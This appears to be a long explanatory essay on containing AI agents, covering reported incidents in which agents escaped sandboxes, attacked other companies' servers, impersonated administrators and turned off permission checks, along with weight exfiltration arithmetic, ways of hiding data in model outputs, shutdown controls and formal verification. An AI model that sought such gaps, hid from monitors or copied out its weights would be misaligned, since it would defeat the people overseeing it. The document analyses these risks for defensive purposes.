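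Whether a worm spreads also depends on its reach and success rate. If each hijacked agent sends the payload to *k* others, and the payload hijacks each one with probability *p*, the number of hijacked agents grows only when *kp* is greater than 1. At a success rate of 0.1%, each agent would have to reach more than 1,000 others. At 5%, it would have to reach more than 20. Better resistance to injection therefore slows a worm and can stop it, but an attacker needs only one payload that works unusually well.

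To fix the package problem by construction, OpenAI could give each run its own read-only collection of packages and discard any changes afterwards. If the runs shared nothing else, nothing an agent did in one run could affect another, a property called noninterference. A shared cache that agents can't write to would still leak a little information between runs, because a package may arrive faster if another agent has already requested it.

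Email and shared documents don't allow this, because people use them to communicate. For these, the available protection is to limit what an agent may do after reading another agent's message, as FLOWSH's labels and multi-CaMeL's split messages do. Agents with open web access can also improvise a channel. According to Moody, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki, used it as a message board, and on 26 May began posing as one of its administrators.

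### Tasks that no model had solved

No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and the benchmark's creators had suggested that some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI found that the unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved.

The obvious explanation is that agents looked for other routes when the intended one was closed. Agents also work longer on tasks they can't solve, which may account for part of the effect, because OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board the longer they were allowed to reason. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses the problem under the heading "Difficult tasks without a safe exit". An agent that could report a task as impossible without penalty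 would have less reason to search its environment for other routes.

Training had made the problem worse. When the expected tools failed, agents in training sometimes completed the task by getting around the restrictions, and they were rewarded for it. In one of the training runs behind the research model, agents probed for workarounds more often as training went on. The message board and the unintended internet access also existed while that model was being trained. A sandbox with gaps can therefore do lasting damage during training, because the model may learn to look for gaps.

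OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the break-in mainly as a security problem, and later concluded that models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Both descriptions are accurate, and they call for different fixes. Removing impossible tasks and rewarding honesty should make agents attack their surroundings less often, but these measures can't guarantee that agents won't, because they work by changing what the model is inclined to do. The outbound control that refused a connection on 9 July worked regardless of why the agent tried to connect.

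### OpenAI's changes

During the first response, OpenAI blocked all outbound traffic from its research containers. Its longer-term design permits only a short list of approved destinations. High-risk workloads may have no route to the internet, direct or through other services, except a cache of web content when a task needs one. Separate network controls apply at the sandbox and at the cluster, the group of machines that runs the sandboxes. Neither the agents nor a compromised service should be able to change these controls. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach.

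The ban on indirect routes addresses the main failure, since the old rule covered only the agents' own connections. It is also much harder to check, because someone has to know every service an agent can reach and everything those services can reach in turn, and a later, unrelated change may add a route. OpenAI acknowledges that such gaps appear by accident and plans to have its own models attack the research environment regularly to find them, though these attacks can't rule out that some gaps remain.

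Using several layers helps only if they don't share a weakness. If two barriers each fail once in a hundred attacks and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in ten thousand. In July, the virtual machine and the outbound controls were separate barriers, but both left Artifactory reachable. An agent that controlled Artifactory didn't need to defeat the outbound controls.

OpenAI now also requires high-risk code to run inside a virtual machine. During the response, it specified micro virtual machines, which are stripped-down versions with fewer features to attack. The security company Trail of Bits tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber could escape from an ordinary virtual machine, and the model succeeded often enough for the tester to conclude that an off-the-shelf one can't contain such a model. Bruce Schneier's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) quotes the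 tester's warning that even a harmless feature such as a display gives an attacker more to exploit.

The remaining changes concern detection. Other models now check the agents' reasoning and actions for signs of cheating, data theft or attempts to get around safeguards, and OpenAI is extending this to all work in which a model uses tools. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a run automatically when nobody responds.

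OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But staff had received an alert two weeks before the breach, traced it to the right test, and let the run continue. The new rule about pausing may therefore matter more than the additional alerts, because it changes the default under uncertainty from continuing the run to stopping it. An automatic stop would make part of the response a fixed rule, though triggering it would still depend on a model's judgement.

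OpenAI also claims that the safeguards in its commercial products would have flagged the agents' actions. Its classifiers would have marked ExploitGym's answers as unsafe. Auto-review, in which a second model checks an agent's riskier tool calls, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI examined. Models attacked the surrounding infrastructure less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the instructions and harness from its commercial products.

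The classifier result is weak evidence about containment because ExploitGym's tasks involve attacking software, and a classifier that blocks dangerous security work would block the test itself, whether or not the agent tried to escape. The auto-review result is more relevant, but OpenAI calls it preliminary, and it comes from runs that the company already knew had gone wrong. It doesn't show how often auto-review would interrupt harmless work or how well it would work against agents that had learned to avoid it. Even after the hundredfold drop, companies run so many agents that rare attempts will still occur, and the boundary has to withstand them.

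The new measures haven't ended the problem. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* reports that the company paused reinforcement learning while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Green writes that in September OpenAI paused this training for its latest internal model after an agent contacted an outside chatbot.

### Sandboxes in ordinary use

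Other security tests went wrong in 2026. Willison reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had attacked real organisations' systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner, Claude did have access and didn't have to break out of the test environment. Moody reports that agents in security tests at the UK's AI Security Institute invented human identities and used them to deceive people.

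Conditions were unusual in that the models had instructions to attack something, the ones at OpenAI ran with reduced safeguards, and many of the tasks may have had no solution. An office worker's agent has little reason to spend days searching for unknown flaws in a package service, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often ordinary sandboxes fail. They do show that a sandbox that contained earlier models may not contain a more capable one that is trying to get out.

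Failures in everyday products have usually been simpler. In July, Pillar Security published a series of sandbox escapes that affected leading coding agents, according to *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026). *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) explains that the agent stayed in its sandbox and wrote a file in the project folder, where it was allowed to write. A trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on the file. Researchers at Parameter Labs found a related weakness in ChatGPT, since fixed, in which content inside a sandboxed preview could influence the page around it and expose a user's private data.

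In both cases, the rule about what the sandboxed code could touch was too narrow to give users the guarantee they wanted. Restricting writes to the project folder protects the rest of the computer only if no program outside the sandbox treats the folder's contents as instructions. Developer tools routinely do this, for example when they read a project's settings. A builder can make the files that control these tools read-only for the agent, or run the tools inside the sandbox too, but either fix requires knowing which tools they are.

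Sandboxes also held in several places during the incident. The agents relayed their traffic through a sandbox on Modal, a cloud company, which they could enter because a customer had left it open to anyone on the internet. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said that the company's isolation was never compromised. On Hugging Face's systems, one agent with a stolen credential tried to list a wider set of resources, but permission checks blocked the request.

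Detection has also failed in everyday use. In August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack on Claude Code's auto mode that by his account succeeds 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the classifier blocked the command. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a container, virtual machine or operating-system sandbox, restricting their network access, keeping personal files and credentials out of reach, and monitoring the agents. Willison agrees that an agent that may attract an attacker needs a sandbox.

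## Keeping model weights inside and being able to shut a model down

OpenAI stopped all use of its research model on 25 July, but this ended the model's activity only if nobody else had a copy. A copy of a language model is a copy of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's safeguards, and the developer can't switch that copy off.

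Developers can partly enforce weight containment and shutdown by construction. They can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights, and they can keep the shutdown controls out of the model's reach.

### A limit that only counts bytes

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These protections included more than 100 security controls, many of them standard practice at other companies. Anthropic singled out a limit on egress bandwidth as more specific to model weights. Egress bandwidth is the rate at which data can leave the computing environments where the weights are stored.

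A device on the outgoing connection can enforce a limit like this without judging intent. It counts bytes and holds back any that exceed the allowance, whether the sender is a thief, a misaligned model or an employee running the wrong backup. Encrypting the data or offering a plausible explanation doesn't change the count. The rule is a safety property and, like Ray's daily cap on transfers, can be enforced with only a counter and a trusted clock.

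Noninterference, the stricter rule that no information about the weights ever leaves, would mean never using the model, because every answer depends on the weights. Lampson's fallback is to limit how much information the channel can carry, which suits weights unusually well because they are so large.

Ryan Greenblatt proposed a stronger version in 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. A developer would cap the total data its servers ever send out, not just the rate, at less than the size of the weights. Even an attacker in full control of the servers couldn't get a complete copy out over the network, whether or not anyone noticed the attack.

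Whether a company could do business under such a cap depends on how much text its model writes. Greenblatt imagined a future model with 100 terabytes of weights that writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for every person on Earth. Software might compress the books to 0.1 bits per token by sending only what a weaker model couldn't have predicted, which would bring them to about 10 terabytes, a tenth the size of the weights. But an experiment with small models only got somewhat below 1 bit per token, and at 1 bit the books would be as large as the weights. Greenblatt, who is not a security expert, thought the idea had about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to get past the data centre's physical security instead, and about a 60% chance of being a useful defence even without a strong guarantee.

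### How long a full copy would take

If the rate of outflow is limited, the minimum time to remove a full copy of the weights is their size divided by the permitted daily outflow. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, or 2,000 gigabytes (GB), which is consistent with the description of Anthropic's weights as "multi-terabyte" in its February 2026 risk report. The daily limits in this table are invented for illustration.

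| Permitted outflow per day | Full copy (2,000 GB) | Compressed 16 times (125 GB) | Compressed 100 times (20 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GB | 200 days | 12.5 days | 2 days |
| 100 GB | 20 days | 30 hours | about 5 hours |
| 1,000 GB | 2 days | 3 hours | about 30 minutes |

The real times would be longer, because legitimate traffic uses some of the allowance. But the calculation assumes a single limit on all outgoing data. If 10,000 servers each had their own allowance of 10 GB a day, an attacker who controlled them all could remove the full copy in about half an hour.

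The compressed columns are realistic enough to worry about. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate that thieves willing to repair the model afterwards could shrink its weights by 16 to 100 times, cutting the time needed to steal them from months to days. They demonstrated 16-fold compression on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models, but their results suggest that larger models may compress even better.

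A bandwidth limit only delays a theft, so somebody has to notice it in time. If staff have a 1% chance of discovering the theft on any given day, a theft that takes 200 days goes unnoticed with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. One that takes 12.5 days goes unnoticed with probability 88%. Anthropic's measure therefore combines construction with detection, and its systems can block suspicious traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use. In its full ASL-3 report, Anthropic called the control experimental and said it expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very difficult for a thief to remove the weights before being detected.

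The limits are still in place. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's report for that month lists them among ten controls that protect the weights. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten and didn't identify which six. Redacting them is a sensible precaution against attackers, but outsiders can't calculate the minimum time without knowing the limit and which connections it covers.

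### What the limit leaves open

A company that sells access to a model has to let the model's answers out. The data centres that serve such models often send and receive hundreds of gigabytes a day, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025). An attacker who controls the servers could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. A commenter on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* calculated that hiding 128 bytes in each of a billion user sessions a month would leak a 0.64-terabyte model in about five and a half months. With ten million sessions a month, it would take more than 40 years. The reply was that a company's most capable model might well send out no more data in total than the size of its weights. That is less likely for cheap models with many users, and Greenblatt accepted that an upload cap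 would protect them less well.

Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, propose checking a model's answers for hidden data. A language model uses random numbers to choose its tokens. If the company records the seed that generated those numbers, a separate trusted server can recompute what the model should have written and flag answers that differ. Small differences between computers still leave an attacker some room to hide data. In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, the check limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity. They estimate this would stretch the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. The check is statistical, but it has a calculated bound on what an attacker can leak undetected, unlike a classifier that guesses whether an answer looks suspicious.

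Bandwidth limits don't protect small secrets such as access keys. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an access key. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the key worked on models including the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. They didn't get any weights, but they didn't need them to use the model. A competitor can also train a model on another model's answers, and Anthropic considers roughly 10,000 transcripts enough for this to be a concern, which is far less data than the weights.

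The company also has to move weights between its own data centres and those of its partners, so some transfers need an exemption. Anthropic requires any employee who needs access to the weights to give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access is temporary. This prevents one person from acting alone, but it depends on the second person's judgement. The ASL-3 standard explicitly excludes protection against insiders who already have access to systems that process weights, and against states that target Anthropic specifically. Limits on network transfers also don't stop a thief from carrying the weights out on a storage device.

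One critic argues in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the weights are at most as secure as the cloud companies that host them. In its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic had promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, and the critic doubts that it could withstand such a team at one of its cloud providers. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that sophisticated insiders are out of scope. The critic answered that the policy lists corporate espionage teams as in scope. On either reading of the policy, a bandwidth limit offers little protection against someone with physical access to the machines.

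Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is unconvinced that Anthropic can reliably stop future models from copying themselves out. He doubts its argument that it would catch an attempt, because Anthropic found Claude's attacks on real organisations only when it reviewed old test runs. A low enough limit on outgoing data would partly answer this objection, because it would slow the copying even if Anthropic didn't notice the attempt.

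Anthropic has considered going further by keeping weights on networks with no outside connection. In May 2026 it doubted that this was feasible within one to two years. By October, according to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, though these lacked matching physical security. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had also built a prototype that checks whether answers in its commercial service come from the right weights.

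### Stopping a model without its cooperation

A language model does nothing unless hardware computes its next token, so an operator can stop an agent by cutting off its computing power. Revoking its credentials or blocking its network access leaves it running but limits what it can affect, which is useful if staff want to investigate. None of these measures stops an ordinary program that the agent has already started on somebody else's machine.

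A builder can guarantee that once an operator gives the stop command, no further tool call takes effect. This is a safety property, and enforcing it doesn't require the model to agree to the command or even know about it. But the agent must have no access to the systems that carry out the command, including the software that assigns jobs to machines and the accounts that control that software.

Keeping an agent separate from the systems that monitor it and shut it down is harder when the agent helps run a company's infrastructure. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a case in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs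 but can't confirm this, because no monitoring covered these agents. An agent with that much control over a cluster might also be able to delete a job meant to monitor it, or restart a job that staff had stopped. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the sub-agents from skipping the checks.

Developers can train a model to be willing to be stopped and test whether it is, but no switch can guarantee that willingness. A well-placed switch works on an unwilling model too. But before anyone uses the switch, an unwilling model has a reason to hide what it is doing so that nobody stops it, or to place a copy of itself where the switch can't reach.

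### The AI Kill Switch Act

The OpenAI incident led Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, to propose a legal requirement that AI models can be stopped. The official record lists their bill, H.R. 9917, as introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. Lieu called it "imperative" that AI systems have a kill switch and that the federal government have clear authority to use it, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026).

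The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to companies that offer outside customers an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have to write rules requiring these companies to be able to:

- stop the model from running
- end all users' access
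- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use
- shut the system down.

The department would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the model or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version.

If the department determines that a "covered incident" has occurred, it could order the company to take proportionate action. Covered incidents include sabotage of a lawful shutdown, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, a model's pursuit of a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. A company that disobeys an order could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

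These rules require a company to be able to shut a model down, and inspectors can test that ability. The rules don't prohibit a model that would resist shutdown, but if a model sabotaged one, the government would have grounds for an order.

The definitions may exclude the incident that prompted the bill. They leave out anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a security test when they broke into Hugging Face. A lawyer could argue that the exemption ended once the agents attacked another company. But the bill covers systems that a company makes available to others, and the research model that did most of the damage was unreleased.

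TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the concern that a shutdown would disrupt businesses that depend on the model. The bill partly addresses this by having the department consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems when it writes the rules, but it doesn't guarantee businesses a replacement.

The government could also order a stop by mistake. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from distributing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to people outside the United States and to foreign nationals inside it. Ma (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the head of a cybersecurity company had seen the research behind the decision and said the research wasn't geared toward offensive purposes. Under the bill, a company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and could later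 go to court, but it would have to obey in the meantime. Delaying the order until the appeal ended would be fairer to a company that had done nothing wrong, but would leave a dangerous model running.

### Deciding in time and finding every copy

A shutdown switch protects people only if somebody uses it soon enough. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the power as applying to a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill itself allows an order only after an incident, and it gives a company 15 days to report one. Some covered incidents, such as concealment, might come before any serious damage, but the government would have to learn of them before it could act. OpenAI already had the power to stop its agents in July, but its responders began using it six days after the break-in had ended.

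A builder can make shutdown depend less on a timely decision by making stopping the default. If an agent's credentials expire every hour unless a person renews them, the agent loses access when nobody acts. "No action with expired credentials" is a safety property that a monitor can enforce. Anthropic already requires privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour, though it does so to limit what a thief can do with stolen credentials. But people who have to renew an agent's access every hour may stop checking what it is doing, as they do with permission prompts.

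The operator also has to know where the model is running. In February 2026, Anthropic offered its main models directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Versions for national security users ran on Amazon's classified clouds, where Anthropic didn't monitor their use. To stop Claude everywhere, a shutdown would have to work on all these routes. Even inside one company, staff can't deliberately stop agents they don't know about. Anthropic discovered its unmonitored sub-agents only because one of them deleted those jobs.

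An order to a developer cannot stop a stolen copy of a model, or a model whose weights the developer has published. The bill also requires a company under an order to preserve the model's weights. Investigators may need them to find out what went wrong, but while the weights exist, someone could steal them and run the model elsewhere.

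## Machine-checked proofs, from an operating-system kernel to the outside world

Sandboxes and the controls that limit outgoing data or shut a model down are all software. Flaws in such software let OpenAI's agents out of their containers and Claude out of Cowork's virtual machine. Testing can find flaws but can't show that none are left, because nobody can try every input. A mathematical proof can cover them all. A small program called a proof checker can confirm each step of a proof written in a formal language, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote the proof.

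A proof can strengthen a guarantee by reducing how much software people must trust. Some researchers want to go further and prove that an AI system won't cause harm in the outside world. Proofs used to take too much work for all but a few small systems, but language models can now write very long ones.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel reduced to the few functions that other software can't safely provide for itself, such as keeping programs out of one another's memory. In 2009, seL4's developers proved that its C code follows a formal specification. Every run the code can produce is one that the specification allows, whatever the programs on top of it do. This rules out whole classes of programming error, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. Attackers often exploit these.

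*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code. At that rate, one person would verify about two lines of code per working day.

The original report, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the boot code that starts the machine and some hand-written assembly code were correct. The developers later proved that the compiled program matches the C code, so on supported platforms a compiler bug can't break the guarantee. seL4's current assumptions still cover the hardware, assembly code and boot code, as well as direct memory access, which lets devices such as network cards read and write memory without going through the processor. A faulty processor or misconfigured network card could therefore break the isolation without contradicting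 the proof.

Secrecy needs a separate proof, because code can follow its specification and still leak. Clarkson and Schneider showed that dropping some of the runs a specification permits can reveal a secret. seL4's developers also proved confidentiality, but only for the channels in their hardware model. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof covers storage channels inside the kernel but not timing channels.

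The proofs also apply only to certain builds. seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists seven, and a developer who changes other settings may end up with an unverified kernel. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that even a verified kernel doesn't make the whole system secure. If a builder uses seL4 to keep an agent's code and the private medical letter in separate compartments, the kernel will enforce the separation. But if the builder also lets the agent's code send requests to a mail program that can read the letter, the kernel will deliver those requests, and the mail program can become a confused deputy.

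### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Claude wrote proofs about existing, widely used open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by fuzzing, which means running software on huge numbers of generated inputs.

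Each library in OSS-Fuzz already had small test programs that pass an input to part of its code. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected outcome of each test into a statement to prove. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs from 123 libraries. They show that for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). No amount of fuzzing could establish this, because there are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs.

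The conditions are narrow:

- Each program is single-threaded, which means that it does one thing at a time.
- It has a fixed amount of memory.
- It runs on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor, a design much less common in servers than x86.
- The proof covers only the library code that the test program uses.

The guarantee doesn't cover the same library in a multithreaded program on an x86 server, although installing the patched version there still removes the bugs that Claude fixed along the way. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) describes a proof that covers a complete Linux process running an x86 program, but says that x86 is notably harder to model.

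Both projects proved properties of the compiled program, which removes the compiler and the programming language from the trusted computing base. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that the remaining base is still huge, because it includes the models of the processor and of how Linux treats a running program. If either model is wrong, a correct proof might not apply to the real machine.

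Even so, the scale is new. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs in a few weeks (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, three times as many as seL4. The comparison overstates Claude's achievement, because seL4's developers proved what their kernel does, while most of Claude's proofs show only that a program doesn't crash. But Claude also proved a result of the stronger kind, that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format conforms to the published standard.

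Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. If a program had to be fixed first, the proof applies to the fixed version. Claude failed to prove some statements, which Anthropic is publishing.

### What a proof adds to a sandbox

A proof holds however skilled the attacker is. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, and a more capable model would probably find more. But if a component is proven free of memory errors, no model can find one there. Tests and monitoring can't give that assurance, because their success against today's models is little evidence that they will work against the next ones.

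Libraries that decode files and network messages are a good place to start, since a proxy or package service uses many of them on data that an agent can choose. The central parts of a sandbox are harder to verify. Kernels, hypervisors and proxies serve many programs at once, so proofs about single-threaded programs don't apply to them. Race conditions are among the most important errors to rule out in a reference monitor, and Janus, an early sandbox from Berkeley, had them.

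Linux's size also makes it hard to verify. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* treats widely used software of under 200,000 lines as the lower-risk target for verification, and Linux has tens of millions of lines. A builder could make the trusted part smaller, for example by running the agent above a microkernel, but would then have to supply everything else that the agent's tools expect from Linux.

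Proofs that software doesn't crash also miss many of the failures that let agents do harm. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with logic bugs, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should work. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for. One such bug made Claude Code read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project. The bug didn't cause a crash or corrupt memory, so a proof of the kind Claude wrote for the 239 programs would still have succeeded.

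The missing rule, "run no command from a project's settings until the user has accepted the project", is a simple safety property, and an engineer could prove that the software obeys it. But someone has to think of the rule first, and if the developers had, they would probably have avoided the bug.

Cowork's proxy is a harder case because it followed its rule exactly, and the user's files still went to an attacker's account at an approved domain. A proof that the proxy enforced its original rule would have been correct, but it would have made the proxy look safer than it was.

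Verified code also depends on the unverified code around it. kirancodes.me describes using Claude to help test lean-zip, an implementation of zlib that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in the language Lean. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the application code. The tests did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered, one of them a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. Because the tests found no bugs in the verified part, they are good evidence for the value of the proofs, but they also suggest that attackers will target whatever the proofs leave out.

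### A proof about the outside world

Sandbox proofs are about what software does. *Guaranteed Safe AI*, a family of proposals, aims at guarantees about what happens to people as a result. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define it by three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
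- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The guarantee can be a proof that a violation never happens or a reliable upper limit on its probability. The verifier can also check each output before it takes effect, acting as a reference monitor that enforces a much more ambitious rule. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked, set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop this approach.

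A world model is necessary when a rule restricts the consequences of actions and not just the actions themselves. An agent can be held to "Send mail only to these five addresses" without a model of the recipients, but "Send no mail that harms the user" requires one, because whether a message does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next.

Two examples from Dalrymple and colleagues show how much depends on the task. One is to have a model translate a program from C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The program could be a short function that computes a checksum, a number used to detect corrupted data. The other is to screen orders for a DNA synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA to a customer's design, so that the machine never makes anything that could be used to harm people.

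| Component | Translating the checksum function | Screening DNA orders |
|---|---|---|
| World model | which inputs are possible, and what each C and Rust instruction does | how any DNA sequence could affect human health |
| Safety specification | for every input, both versions return the same number, and the Rust version reads no memory outside the input | the machine makes nothing that could contribute to a pathogen or toxin |
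| Verifier | a proof checker | a proof checker, or a calculated limit on the risk |

In the first example, a programmer can write the specification in a few lines, and everything that matters happens inside the computer. The model that writes the Rust code does not need to be reliable, because an incorrect translation has no valid proof and nobody uses it. Larger programs are harder, because the two versions may be organised differently and the original may contain bugs that nobody wants to preserve.

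In the second example, the verifier has no reliable basis for a proof. Biologists can't predict what an arbitrary new sequence will do in a human body, and "could contribute to" has no clear limit, since much ordinary medical research also involves pathogens. An engineer could replace the specification with "make nothing that matches this list of known pathogens". Dalrymple and colleagues count such a machine among the easy early applications, and it would be useful. But the proof would cover only the list, so a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed would pass.

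A more conservative world model doesn't solve this. If it allows for every effect that biologists can't rule out, the verifier can't prove most new sequences safe, and the machine rejects them. Monitors that enforce secrecy also block too much, but they do so because they can observe only one run, while here the cause is ignorance about the world.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, a requirement for which the specification itself can't be written with confidence. People disagree about whether some advice is harmful, and the effects of advice depend on the listener's circumstances. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but then somebody has to read its beliefs reliably from billions of weights. A measurable substitute for harm might match people's judgement in ordinary cases but stop matching it once a capable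 system searches for outputs that satisfy the substitute.

### Critics and replies

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a testing library (Hypothesis) that about a million developers use, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a proof relative to a world model hasn't solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort asking what could go wrong. Hatfield-Dodds also says that an earlier proposal to require proofs that synthesised DNA is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

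In a passage quoted in the reply to critics, Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes a related point about the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers could guarantee that the program would run as designed, but not that the rover would land successfully, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer.

Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answers both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model can support a guarantee without being exact, as long as its predictions are never wrong. For example, it can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. It can also leave some things open, such as which of a wide range of actions a person will take, and the verifier then has to show that the system is safe in every case. Ammann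 also proposes comparing the world model's predictions with sensor readings while the system runs, and switching to a simpler backup controller if they differ.

This is a good answer for physical machines. A self-driving car can assume that other drivers may brake at any moment, and if its predictions fail, it can slow down and stop. The approach works less well for an agent that sends email. If we assume the recipient may do anything with a message, no message is provably harmless, and a backup controller can't take back a message already sent.

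Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least writes them down for others to check. They give a simple calculation. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps. A system that the verifier has proved safe relative to the model is then safe in reality with probability at least

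(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000, and one turn of a coding agent can include hundreds of tool calls. The true probability may be much higher, since an error in the model needn't lead to harm. A bigger weakness is that someone has to know ε. Engineers can estimate it for springs and motors by measuring them, but they have nothing comparable to measure for people's reactions or for attacks nobody has thought of yet.

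Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small language model has a few billion weights, far more than verification tools can handle, and that treating its rounded numbers as exact makes any conclusion irrelevant. This objection has a clearer answer, because Guaranteed Safe AI doesn't require proofs about the weights. If the verifier checks each output, the model can stay a black box, as it does in CaMeL and TACIT. The guarantee then covers only what an output can be shown to do.

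Some advocates would avoid the outside world by having AI write verified software instead of acting on its own. Hatfield-Dodds likes the software but doubts that this would replace agents, because anyone can put the AI that writes it in a short loop and let it choose actions. One reader, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, said that better software security is "not really an AI safety agenda". That seems too strong after OpenAI's incident, in which a misbehaving model reached another company's servers largely through software flaws. But it is a fair reply to anyone who thinks verified software would make it safe to give agents real authority, since an agent that can send email can do harm without exploiting a bug.

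### Finding the proof or stating what to prove

Language models have made finding proofs far easier. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reported that Claude had written a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, 13 million lines of Lean, in 11 days. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had expected proofs to suit language models especially well. If a model invents a step that doesn't follow, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. He also expected the difficulty to move to defining the specification, where no checker can help.

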